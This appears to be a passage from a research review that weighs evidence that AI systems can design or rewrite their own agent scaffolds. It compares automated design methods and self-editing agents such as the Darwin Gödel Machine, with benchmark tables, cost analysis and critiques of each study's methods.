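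The gap between scores from different scaffolds on SWE-bench has also shrunk. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists published scores of 23.2% to 38.8% for GPT-4o in different scaffolds and 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is 73.2% to 77.6%, although that group has fewer scaffolds and mixes two models. Better models raised the score of one scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5.

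Hu and colleagues report that OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 percentage points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. Some narrowing is inevitable as scores approach 100%, but the lead also shrank relative to the room for improvement. It equaled 29% of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed with the older model and 16% with the newer one.

Their own experiments on SWE-bench Pro had less clear results. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the oldest Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. That is a change of about ten tasks out of 300, which could be noise. In the DeepSeek family, OpenCode gave little help to the weakest model, more to those in the middle and almost none to the strongest.

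ProgramBench showed the opposite pattern. Older models did no better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, and only the newest consistently benefited from the larger scaffold. The researchers suggest that the tasks partly explain the difference, since building a whole program requires more organisation than fixing a bug. They also suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on problems like those in SWE-bench. If so, mini-SWE-agent succeeds partly because the tasks are familiar, and models may still need more support on unfamiliar ones.

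Training can also make a model depend on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models trained on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when researchers moved them to another. A scaffold that works well for one model may therefore need another redesign for its successor.

Absorption limits how long a scaffold gain can contribute to recursive self-improvement. If the next model would have behaved the same way without the new scaffold, the redesign only brought the benefit forward by a few months. That could still speed up AI development if researchers used the better agent to build the next model sooner.

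### Weak starting scaffolds

The size of a gain also depends on the starting scaffold. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) started from a 142-line scaffold that allowed Gemini 3.8 Flash only 12 turns per task. The model solved 5% of 40 held-out issues from SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified. Most runs used up their turns rereading large files. An automated process then changed the scaffold to shorten old file contents, limit how much of a file the agent saw at once, and block it from submitting empty or untested changes. The success rate rose to 40% with the same 12-turn limit.

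Most of the eightfold improvement probably came from removing obstacles that ordinary scaffolds don't have. The same model solved 94.9% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2 with mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold written by people. We can't subtract one score from the other, because the benchmarks differ and mini-SWE-agent had a much looser budget. The result shows that an automated process can repair a bad scaffold, which is useful, but not that it can improve on the best one.

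In an extreme case from a study that Liu and Han cite, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. That 54-point gap is larger than any difference between good scaffolds in the comparisons above. Hu and colleagues' work on mini-SWE-agent is a milder example. Their full set of added components raised Qwen3.7-Max's ProgramBench score by 7.4 points over the minimal scaffold, but the result was still slightly below those of existing products, OpenCode and Claude Code.

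A test of progress at the frontier therefore has to start from the best available scaffold for the same model and give both versions the same budget. People who work on mature scaffolds do not find such gains easily either. In another study that Liu and Han cite, 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold did not significantly improve a fixed model's score but nearly doubled its token use.

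## Can AI design better scaffolds than people do?

The argument's second premise is that AI can improve scaffolds with little or no human help. Since 2024, researchers have tested this with systems where a separate improver redesigns a task agent's scaffold. The new designs usually beat simple scaffolds. By 2026 the best systems had also matched some scaffolds that experts had tuned for the same benchmark, and sometimes beat them by a task or two. When models had to build an agent from scratch, most did worse than people.

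### Propose, test and archive

Early automated methods mostly rewrote prompts and left the rest of the scaffold alone. Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, let the improver write the whole agent as a Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer. A framework of under 100 lines handles basics such as calling the model. Their system, Meta Agent Search, works as follows:

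1. The archive starts with well-known human designs, such as majority voting and debate.
2. The improver reads the archive, describes a new design and writes the code for it. It then reviews the design twice to check that it is new.
3. The system runs the new agent on a set of validation questions. If the code crashes, the improver has up to five attempts to fix it.
4. The agent and its score go into the archive, and the loop starts again. A full search takes 25 or 30 rounds.

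The improver ran on GPT-4 and the task agents on the cheaper GPT-3.5. On held-out reading comprehension questions, the best new agent scored 79.4 and the best human design scored 65.8. In maths, the scores were 53.4 and 39.0. In general knowledge and science, the gains were only 3 to 4 points, about the same as the margin of error. Hu, Lu and Clune suspected that GPT-3.5 did not know enough to answer those questions with any scaffold.

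The archive seemed to help. In a search on grid puzzles, the best agent had an elaborate feedback step that combined ideas from rounds 5, 11 and 12. Those ideas had not scored well when they first appeared. But one search that seems to build on earlier ideas is weak evidence, because the same number of independent attempts might have produced an equally good agent.

### AFlow and GEPA

Meta Agent Search keeps its designs in one growing list. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AFlow*, arranged them in a tree, in which each workflow is a small change to its parent. In each round, the system picks an existing workflow and the improver makes one change, such as adding a voting step or rewording a prompt. The improver first sees which earlier changes to that workflow helped and which hurt. The system then runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions. The chance of picking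 workflow i from n candidates is

P(i) = 0.2 × 1/n + 0.8 × exp[0.4(sᵢ − s_max)] / Σⱼ exp[0.4(sⱼ − s_max)]

where sᵢ is the workflow's score and s_max is the best score so far. The exponential part favours high scorers, while the 1/n part gives every candidate some chance. The blank starting template always remains a candidate, so the search can back out of a dead end.

AFlow averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the improver and GPT-4o-mini running the workflows. Majority voting, the best manual method, averaged 76.0, and a single model call averaged 72.8. AFlow's largest gain over voting was 9.8 points, on a programming benchmark. People had given AFlow some ready-made components, including one that tests code, whereas the manual methods were general prompting techniques.

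Zhang and colleagues also reran Meta Agent Search, which averaged 67.2, below the score of a single call with no workflow. A rival team may not get a system's best performance, but the result shows that an automated search can make an agent worse.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) returns to editing only prompts but gives the improver much more to read. GEPA runs the agent on a few tasks and records its reasoning, its tool calls and any error messages. The improver uses this record to work out what went wrong, then rewrites one prompt. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set.

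GEPA also keeps versions that are the best on at least one task, even if their average score is poor, and picks the next one to edit from these. Across four benchmarks, this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always editing the version with the best average raised it by only 6.1 points, because the search soon stopped finding improvements.

On six benchmarks, GEPA added 9.6 points with Qwen3 8B and 12.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini. Training Qwen3 8B's weights by reinforcement learning added 3.7 points and used about six times as many runs. However, the starting prompts were minimal. One just told the model to produce a search query from a question and a summary. GEPA's gains show that AI can write good prompts where nobody has tried hard, which is easier than beating an expert's prompts.

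### Does the improver learn from its earlier designs?

If later designs do not benefit from earlier ones, the loop only makes many independent attempts and keeps the best. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, tested whether they do benefit, using the four benchmarks from Hu, Lu and Clune, which cover reading, maths, knowledge and science. Their improver ran on GPT-4o and their task agents on GPT-3.5. Each search started from seven human designs and produced 30 new ones.

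The versions of the experiment differed only in which designs the improver received before each attempt. In one version, it received every earlier design. In another, it received only the seven human designs, so no attempt built on earlier ones. In an "evolutionary" version, it received the seven designs with the best scores so far. The table gives scores on held-out questions for the design that did best on the training questions, averaged over three runs.

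| Benchmark | Best human design | Improver sees all designs | Improver sees none of its own | Improver sees the best seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (DROP) | 64.8 | 71.9 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| Maths (MGSM) | 38.4 | 41.2 | 51.8 | 53.5 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 62.8 | 66.2 | 67.8 | 65.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 30.0 | 29.7 | 31.3 | 28.5 |
| Average | 49.0 | 52.2 | 55.9 | 55.2 |

The improver's designs scored 52.2 when it was shown all its earlier designs and 55.9 when it was shown none. Most of the gap comes from maths. On the other three benchmarks the difference was less than 2 points, and there were only three runs, so the evidence that seeing earlier designs does harm is fairly thin. But there is no sign that it helped. Even showing the improver a selection of its best designs did no better on average than showing it none.

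*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reported the opposite result. Its improver, Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, had a folder for every earlier scaffold, containing the code, the scores and complete logs of what the task agent did. It searched these folders with ordinary command-line tools, so it did not have to take in everything at once. In the most demanding experiment, it read a median of 82 files per round.

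Lee and colleagues then restricted what the improver could see, using a text classification task. These are the best accuracies on the selection benchmark:

- full history, including logs: 56.7%
- independent attempts from the same starting scaffold: 44.2%
- earlier code and scores, without logs: 41.3%
- earlier code and scores, with summaries instead of logs: 38.7%

This fits El and colleagues' finding better than it first appears. Their improver saw code and scores, and in both studies access to that kind of history was no better than starting afresh. Access to the full logs did improve the results, probably because they show why a design failed. In one search, for example, the improver combined bug fixes with a rewritten prompt, and scores fell. It identified the prompt as the likely cause, tested the fixes separately, and later switched to a safer change that added to the scaffold without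 altering what already worked. This produced the best scaffold of the search.

A strong improver may also be necessary. Lee and colleagues think this approach became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents became much better.

### Against expert scaffolds

The text classification scaffold from Meta-Harness averaged 48.6% on held-out questions from three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the best human design. It also put less than a quarter as much text into the model's prompts. On nine datasets not used in the search, its lead was smaller, at 73.1% to 70.2%.

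Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 tasks, is a harder test of the premise because several teams compete to build the best scaffold for it. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Meta-Harness scaffold solved 76.4% of the tasks. Terminus-KIRA, an expert-made scaffold that the search used as a starting point, solved 74.7%, or about one and a half fewer tasks. Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to choose the Meta-Harness scaffold and to score it, so a lead this small could be luck. Another human-made scaffold, ForgeCode, had a reported score of 81.8%, though they could not reproduce it from the public code.

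*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) learns from one set of tasks, chooses among scaffolds with a second and is tested on a third. The sets come from different groups, such as different software projects, so fixes that suit only one project should not raise the final score.

In each round, AutoSaddler runs the current scaffold on a small batch of training tasks. The improver searches the logs and the scaffold's code for the causes of failures, then writes a patch. If the patch improves results on the same batch, the system tests it on the selection tasks. The improver then records which tasks the patch fixed or broke, and uses these notes to combine the best earlier patches into the next scaffold.

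With Opus 4.6 as both improver and task model, AutoSaddler gained 9.0 points on GAIA2 (assistant tasks on a simulated phone), 9.6 on SWE-Bench Pro and 10.0 on Terminal-Bench 2. The table gives the percentage of held-out tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Starting scaffold | GEPA | Meta-Harness | AutoSaddler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA2 | 53.0 | 54.6 | 53.2 | 62.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 37.3 | 42.5 | 35.3 | 46.9 |
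| Terminal-Bench 2 (40 tasks) | 40.0 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 50.0 |

These are among the better results for automated design, because the final tasks were new to the system. But each comes from a single search, so they are less precise than they look. When Park and colleagues repeated the GAIA2 search, the new scaffold scored 58.6, a gain of 5.6 points instead of 9.0. The starting scaffolds were also ordinary. The only comparison with an expert-tuned scaffold was on Terminal-Bench, where AutoSaddler beat Terminus-KIRA's score of 47.5 by one task out of 40.

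In these reruns, Meta-Harness gained almost nothing on GAIA2 and lost 2 points on SWE-Bench Pro. Park and colleagues had to adapt it to scaffolds spread over many files, which may have hurt its results. But a method that works well for its inventors may also work less well when others use it.

The checks on new patches mattered more than any other part of AutoSaddler. Without the selection tasks and the notes, its GAIA2 score fell to 50.6, below that of the scaffold it started from. In that version, one patch added a tool for sending progress messages and forced the agent to use it in place of the normal messaging tool. The agent then failed 22% of the selection tasks that the original scaffold could solve, up from 8%. The complete system produced a similar patch but rejected it.

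### When does automated design pay for itself?

A search costs money before the new scaffold has answered a single question, and the new scaffold may also cost more to run. El and colleagues therefore compared the cost per correct answer. If the search costs C₀ and each question then costs c, answering n questions costs C₀ + n × c. Suppose the new design answers a share p of questions correctly, and the human design costs c_h per question and answers a share p_h correctly. The new design becomes cheaper per correct answer once

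n > C₀ / (c_h × p/p_h − c)

If the bottom of the fraction is zero or negative, the new design never pays for itself.

*Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one AFlow search. Suppose, using invented figures, that a human design costs $0.006 per question and gets 60% right, which is one cent per correct answer, while the design found by the search costs $0.0065 per question and gets 75% right. At one cent per correct answer, 75% accuracy would cost $0.0075 per question, so the new design saves $0.001 per question and recovers the $44 after 44,000 questions. If the new design cost $0.008 per question, it would never recover the $44, despite being much more accurate.

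In El and colleagues' experiments, automated design recovered its cost only on the reading and knowledge benchmarks, after about 15,000 questions, and only when the improver started each attempt from scratch. It never did so on the other two benchmarks, even though accuracy on one of them, maths, rose from 38.4% to 51.8%. For a gain that large not to pay off at any scale, the new agents must have cost at least a third more per question, so some of the extra accuracy may have come from extra computation.

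Cost per correct answer is a suitable measure for routine questions whose answers are easy to check. It undervalues a scaffold that can solve problems the old one could not, which would matter most in research. Fifteen thousand uses is also not many for a popular coding agent.

### The Meta-Agent Challenge

In the systems described so far, people designed the search and often supplied a working scaffold to improve. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general-purpose coding agent could design the search and build the scaffold itself. The agent receives instructions, a template for the new agent's interface, and a service that scores any version on a set of practice tasks. It has 12 hours, or 24 for the two domains with longer tasks, to build the best agent it can. Afterwards, an automatic checker runs the finished agent on hidden test tasks.

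The finished agent must use a fixed model, so a strong improver cannot raise the score by solving the tasks itself. The model is Qwen3-8B for maths, science and competitive programming, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for bug fixing and command-line work. The practice and test tasks also differ. In science, for example, the practice questions come from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark and the test questions from GPQA Diamond.

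Lu and colleagues tested seven models in each of the first three domains and nine in each of the other two. They ran each of the 39 combinations of model and domain three times. The table shows the best average in each domain, as a percentage of test tasks solved.

| Domain | Human baseline | Best AI-designed agents | Improver's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (AIME) | 73.3 | 78.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
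| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 59.7 | 57.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 55.5 | 55.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 63.7 | 60.9 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
| Command line (Terminal-Bench 2) | 32.6 | 39.3 | Claude Opus 4.7 |

Only 5 of the 39 combinations beat the human average. Three are in the table, and the other two were Opus 4.6 in maths, by one point, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro on command-line tasks, by two points.

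The human baselines varied in how hard they were to beat. For bug fixing and command-line work, the baseline was Terminus 2, an established scaffold. In the other three domains, it appears to have been an unoptimised minimal agent with a standard prompt. The best AI-designed agents in those domains relied on majority voting, so the maths result may mainly show that voting beats a single attempt.

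Opus 4.7's command-line result is much stronger. Its three agents solved 36.0%, 39.3% and 42.7% of the test tasks, and all beat Terminus 2's best run, at 34.8%. They may also have beaten the best human scaffold for Haiku 4.5. On the public leaderboard that Lee and colleagues used, that model scored 35.5% in Goose, the highest-scoring human-made scaffold. Meta-Harness reached 37.6% with the same model. The comparison is rough, because Terminus 2 scored 4 points higher in the Meta-Agent Challenge than on the leaderboard. But Opus 4.7 practised on a different version of Terminal-Bench, so it could not choose a design on the test tasks, as Meta-Harness did.

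Results varied widely between runs. In a third of the combinations, the standard deviation was above 10 points, while the highest for any human baseline was 5.3. Opus 4.6's three bug-fixing agents scored 60.0%, 51.2% and 21.6%. Sonnet 4.6's science agents scored 56.5%, 58.5% and zero. Several zero scores came from agents that did not save their answers as they worked and lost everything when they ran out of time. A developer could avoid many such failures by running the process several times and keeping the agent with the best practice score, but this would multiply the cost.

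The winning designs were simple. In maths, science and programming, they sent the model the same question several times with varied prompts, ran code where useful, and chose the answer by vote. None of the top agents used the elaborate tree searches or teams of planners and workers common in research papers. The best bug-fixing agent was a basic loop with a few tools. Before the first model call, it searched the project for any function names in the bug report. It blocked edits to test files, and before submitting it checked that it had changed something and that the code had no syntax errors.

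These are sensible choices, but experienced engineers already make them. The experiment is better evidence that AI can assemble known techniques well than that it can invent new ones.

### Do the negative results still hold?

El and colleagues' numbers are out of date because they come from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which are several generations old. Meta-Harness has since shown that a stronger improver with access to full logs can learn from its earlier attempts. The break-even formula still applies, but the figure of 15,000 questions depends on old prices and models. The new scaffold also need not cost more to run, since Meta-Harness used shorter prompts in text classification.

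The Meta-Agent Challenge is more recent, but its count of 5 out of 39 is a poor measure of what the best models can do. The count includes several weak improvers, such as MiniMax-M2.7, whose bug-fixing agents solved less than 1% of the tasks. The strongest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 4.7 was tested in only two domains. Developers have since released stronger models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

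A single model update, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, raised the average score of the agents the model designed from 44.3% to 60.9% in bug fixing and from 26.2% to 39.3% on the command line, where Opus 4.7 also finished in 46% less time. If later models have improved at anything like this rate, they would probably beat most of the baselines. Two of Opus 4.7's three bug-fixing agents already scored above the human average, but the third brought its average below the human average.

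The challenge also requires the improver to start from a blank template, which is rarely necessary in real development. An AI company that already has a good scaffold would not make its improver start from scratch. AutoSaddler started from existing scaffolds and made gains on all three of its benchmarks with Opus 4.6, an older model than Opus 4.7.

However, better scaffolds may bring smaller gains in future, because the strongest models already perform about equally well in several human-made scaffolds on standard bug-fixing tasks.

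### Why beating people would not be enough

If an improver consistently designed better scaffolds than experts, that would strongly support the second premise, but it would not yet be recursion. When Opus 4.7 designs a good command-line agent for Haiku 4.5, the same Opus 4.7 still does the next design task in the same scaffold.

The process would start to become recursive if the improver used the new scaffold itself. This is quite feasible with Meta-Harness, because its improver is a coding agent and one of the scaffolds it designs is for command-line work. Lee and colleagues did not report trying it. Hu, Lu and Clune had already proposed improving the improver as future work in 2024, since their improver was also an agent.

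Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*, describe how a second loop could do this. The ordinary loop spends K rounds improving a scaffold for one task. The additional loop changes the improver's own prompts, tools or scoring rules, and keeps a change only if the resulting scaffolds are better. In symbols, it looks for the improver setup Λ that maximises

average over tasks t of [best score on t after K rounds with Λ]

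This method directly measures how well an improver improves scaffolds, and none of the experiments above does that for a redesigned improver. Seong and colleagues proposed it but reported no experiments. It would be expensive, because testing each change to the improver takes a whole set of searches. At $44 per search, testing one change on ten tasks would cost $440, before any repeat runs to rule out luck. The agent running the additional loop would also stay the same, unless it could edit itself.

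## How does an agent rewrite its own scaffold?

An agent that edits its own scaffold needs a way to tell good changes from bad ones. The first rigorous design for such a system required a mathematical proof that each change was an improvement. Agents built on language models rely on test scores instead, and several have greatly raised their scores by rewriting their own prompts, tools and control code. But most started from weak scaffolds, and in every case people set part of the improvement process in advance.

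### From proof to testing

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

The program starts with two parts. One works on tasks, and the other searches for proofs. The search begins from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's own code, the environment, and a utility function that measures success. It looks for a piece of new code together with a proof that

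utility of switching to the new code now > utility of keeping the old code and continuing to search

When the search succeeds, the new code takes over and may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher. The proof also shows that switching now is better than continuing to search, even counting the better rewrites the program might find later. Because utility covers the program's whole future, the proof accounts for how the change would affect all later changes.

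Some of these proofs could be easy. If the program finds a way to double the speed of part of its proof searcher, and it will run for a long time, the time saved clearly outweighs the time needed to make the change. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove, so the machine must ignore some good rewrites because it cannot prove they are good. Limits on time and memory rule out many more. Ten years after the proposal, one of Schmidhuber's co-authors, Bas Steunebrink, told the AI safety research institute MIRI that an implementation was still "ongoing work" (*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, 2013), and nobody has built a complete one since.

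Language models make it even harder to prove that a change will help, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a new tool will affect a model's behavior. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tool for running tests may help one agent and confuse another, so in practice the way to find out is to try it.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise. The user limits the chance that the system will ever accept a change that doesn't help, and the system divides that chance among its decisions. With a limit of 5%, for example, the first decision might get 2.5%, the next 1.25%, and so on, so the total never passes 5%. As each decision's share shrinks, changes need stronger evidence, so the system has to test more and misses more improvements.

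Most self-editing agents test a change more simply, by running the changed agent on a benchmark and looking at its score. Unlike Schmidhuber's proof, the score measures only how well the agent does the benchmark's tasks, not how the change affects later changes.

### An improver applied to itself

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with a short improver program. It took in a piece of code and a scoring function, asked a language model for several better versions of the code, and returned the version with the highest score. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can take itself as input:

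Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here L is the language model. Iₜ₋₁ appears twice because the old improver is both the program making the revisions and the code being revised. The scoring function û rates an improver by running it on ordinary tasks and averaging the scores of its solutions.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string has a label that records whether a hidden subset of its bits contains an odd number of ones, but some labels are wrong. A solution has to predict the labels of new strings. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new puzzles rose over the first three rounds of self-improvement. GPT-4 rediscovered several standard search methods, such as keeping the best attempts and developing each one further.

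The gains also carried over to other tasks, though unevenly. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, the original improver's solutions scored 21.2% and a fourth-round improver's scored 75.1%. On a problem about assigning facilities to locations, they scored 20.6% and 22.1%.

Weaker models made their scaffolds worse. With GPT-3.5, only 3 of 25 runs gained 3% or more, and average performance fell. In some runs, GPT-3.5 wrote an improver that replaced random pieces of text in the code it was editing. Short solutions often still worked after this, but the much longer improver did not. The damaged improver then carried out the next round, so harm could compound just as gains could. Mixtral, an open model, declined more slowly, mainly because most of its edits were trivial. Today's leading models are far stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023, so this barrier no longer applies to them.

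Zelikman and colleagues did not consider STOP full recursive self-improvement, because the model never changed.

### One agent for both jobs

STOP's improver was a single function. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent, which both fixed bugs and edited its own code. In each round, the best agent so far looked through an archive of earlier versions and their results, chose an improvement, and made it. The system then tested the new version and added it to the archive.

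"Best" meant the highest value of

U = 0.5 × score + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds)

with U cut in half if the agent ran out of time. By this formula, an agent that instantly gave up on every task would get 0.5. So would one that solved every task but used up the full $10 and five minutes each time. The rule therefore favoured cheap, fast agents as well as accurate ones.

The experiment ran for 15 rounds, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cost about $7,000. The success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53% in round 14, after reaching 47% in round 9 and falling to 27% in round 13. With only 50 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, so small differences between rounds could easily be chance. The overall rise is much too large to be luck.

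Much of the early gain came from removing handicaps. The first version could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow, and the system cancelled any task after five minutes. The agent soon wrote itself tools to edit part of a file. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that the short time limit probably pushed the starting score below what Claude 3.5 Sonnet would normally get.

A second experiment, on maths and science questions, produced little improvement. OpenAI's o3-mini on its own scored 87% on the maths benchmark and 79% on the science benchmark. The starting agent, which handed many of the questions to o3-mini, averaged only 76% across the two, so the scaffold mostly hurt performance on these questions.

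Neither experiment had a control with a fixed improver, so they can't show how much the self-editing contributed.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Always building on the best agent can trap a system in an early idea. Robeyns and colleagues noticed that their agent's first proposals strongly influenced its later ones, which were often variations on the same theme. The Darwin Gödel Machine, developed mainly at the University of British Columbia and the Japanese company Sakana AI, keeps a wide range of versions as possible starting points:

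1. The archive starts with one agent, which has a frozen model and two tools, a command line and a basic file editor.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, with better odds for agents that score well and have few working children.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a feature request for a programmer.
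4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
5. The system tests the child on 10 benchmark tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more. On SWE-bench, the most promising children get another 140.
6. Every child that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. The system discards the others and returns to step 2.

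In step 2, the chance of picking an agent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the agent's score, from 0 to 1, and n is its number of working children. An agent that scores 50% and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as that of an untried agent that scores 20%. The system therefore returns to weaker agents once it has explored the strong ones.

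Each run produced 80 children. On SWE-bench Verified, nearly half of them lost the ability to edit code, but the best agent solved 50.0% of 200 tasks, up from 20.0% for the original. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have missed it.

The other benchmark was Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks the system used to select agents, but from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Part of the larger gain probably came from luck or overfitting to those 50 tasks. The SWE-bench result has no similar check, because its 200 tasks include the 60 that the system used to judge most agents.

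The edits were practical. The original editor could only display or overwrite a whole file, while the best SWE-bench agent could view selected lines and replace a single passage. It also checked its own bug fixes and tried again if a fix was empty or changed only the test files. Later changes made the agent produce several fixes and use another model call to choose among them. High-scoring agents generally cost more to run than the original, so some of the gain required extra computation.

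### What produced the gains?

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed or changed. The Polyglot scores in this table are for the 50-task set.

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

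In a version where the original agent made every edit, the improver never got better, but the system still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench. Letting the new agents edit themselves added at most the remaining 11. The archive mattered more, because without it one bad edit made every later edit harder and the system made almost no progress.

The budgets were also unequal. The full SWE-bench run took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs with a fixed improver or no archive cost about $10,000 each. The full system probably cost more partly because it produced more promising agents, which go through more tests and cost more to run. The fixed improver's gains had also tapered off early, so more money might not have helped it much, but the comparison does not rule out that it would have. The SWE-bench scores also appear to come from one run of each version. On Polyglot, three runs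 of the full system gave similar results, averaging 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Testing accounted for much of the cost. Running an agent on 60 tasks cost about $350 for SWE-bench and $5 for Polyglot. Testing the 41 or so working child agents on 60 SWE-bench tasks each would therefore have cost over $14,000, before any of the longer tests.

The final SWE-bench agent did about as well as OpenHands, the best human-built agent with public code at the time, which scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks with the same model. Private commercial agents did better. On Polyglot, the final agent clearly beat Aider, an open-source tool that people had developed and tested against that benchmark for over a year. However, Polyglot's usual rules let an agent see the test results once and try again, which this experiment did not allow.

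Matching OpenHands without a human programmer was an achievement in 2025. But the size of the improvement depended as much on the low starting point as on the agent's changes. The starting score was well below the published scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in human-built scaffolds.

The final scaffold also raised the scores of other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, scored 19.0% in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the final one, so the better model brought no gain until the scaffold improved. A very simple human-designed scaffold could achieve most of this 40-point gain, since the same model scores 52.8% on the full benchmark in mini-SWE-agent. With o3-mini, the score rose from 23.0% to 33.0%.

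The Polyglot agent transferred poorly to other models. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues cite these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but gains of about one point are weak support for that claim.

The researchers also tested each agent on the other benchmark. The agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The Polyglot agent raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. Fixing bugs in large projects apparently led to more widely useful tools than solving short exercises.

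### Edits based on recurring failures

The Darwin Gödel Machine used o1 to decide what to change. In *Self-Harness*, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues posted in June 2026, the model that does the tasks also works out what is wrong with its scaffold. They tested this with three models, each starting from a minimal scaffold.

The system first runs the agent on a set of tasks and groups its failures by cause. Two runs that both ended in a timeout go into different groups if the agent was stuck repeating a command in one and waiting for a download in the other. The model then proposes several small edits, each aimed at one recurring failure. It can change only certain parts of the scaffold, such as instructions, tools and limits on tool use. The system tests each edit on the original tasks and on a second set whose logs the model never sees. It merges only the edits that raise at least one of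 the two scores and lower neither.

Different models needed different scaffold edits. MiniMax M2.5 often finished without producing the required file, so its new instructions told it to create a first version early. A new rule also required it to change course after 50 tool messages. In one task, Qwen3.5 wrote the required program, repeatedly failed to edit it, and finally deleted it. With the edited scaffold, a tool error triggered a reminder to create the missing file, and the agent completed the task.

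The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded across both sets of tasks, before and after the edits.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2 (64 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | AppWorld (180 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.2 → 53.9 | 46.0 → 52.5 | 48.6 → 58.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 18.0 → 36.7 | 19.5 → 41.5 | 22.5 → 52.2 |
| GLM-5 | 46.1 → 57.0 | 52.0 → 55.5 | 44.4 → 85.0 |

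The largest gain was on AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks across several simulated apps. The useful edits there made agents retrieve all the relevant data and correctly mark tasks as finished.

All nine combinations improved on both sets of tasks, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the system rejected any edit that lowered either score. Although the paper calls the second set "held-out", the system also used its scores to decide which edits to keep, so it was part of the selection benchmark. Hiding that set's logs from the model did stop it from tailoring its edits to those tasks. Some gains were also tiny. GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the second set of SWE-bench tasks was one more success in 66 attempts.

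Self-Harness shows that a model can diagnose and repair its own scaffold without help from a stronger model. But the main experiments compare only the first and last scaffolds, so they do not show whether the edited scaffold helped the model propose better edits.

### Is skill at coding also skill at self-editing?

The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its developers' stated assumption that an agent that scores higher on coding benchmarks is better at coding, and therefore better at editing itself. Schmidhuber's machine did not need this assumption, because its proofs covered the effect of each change on later ones.

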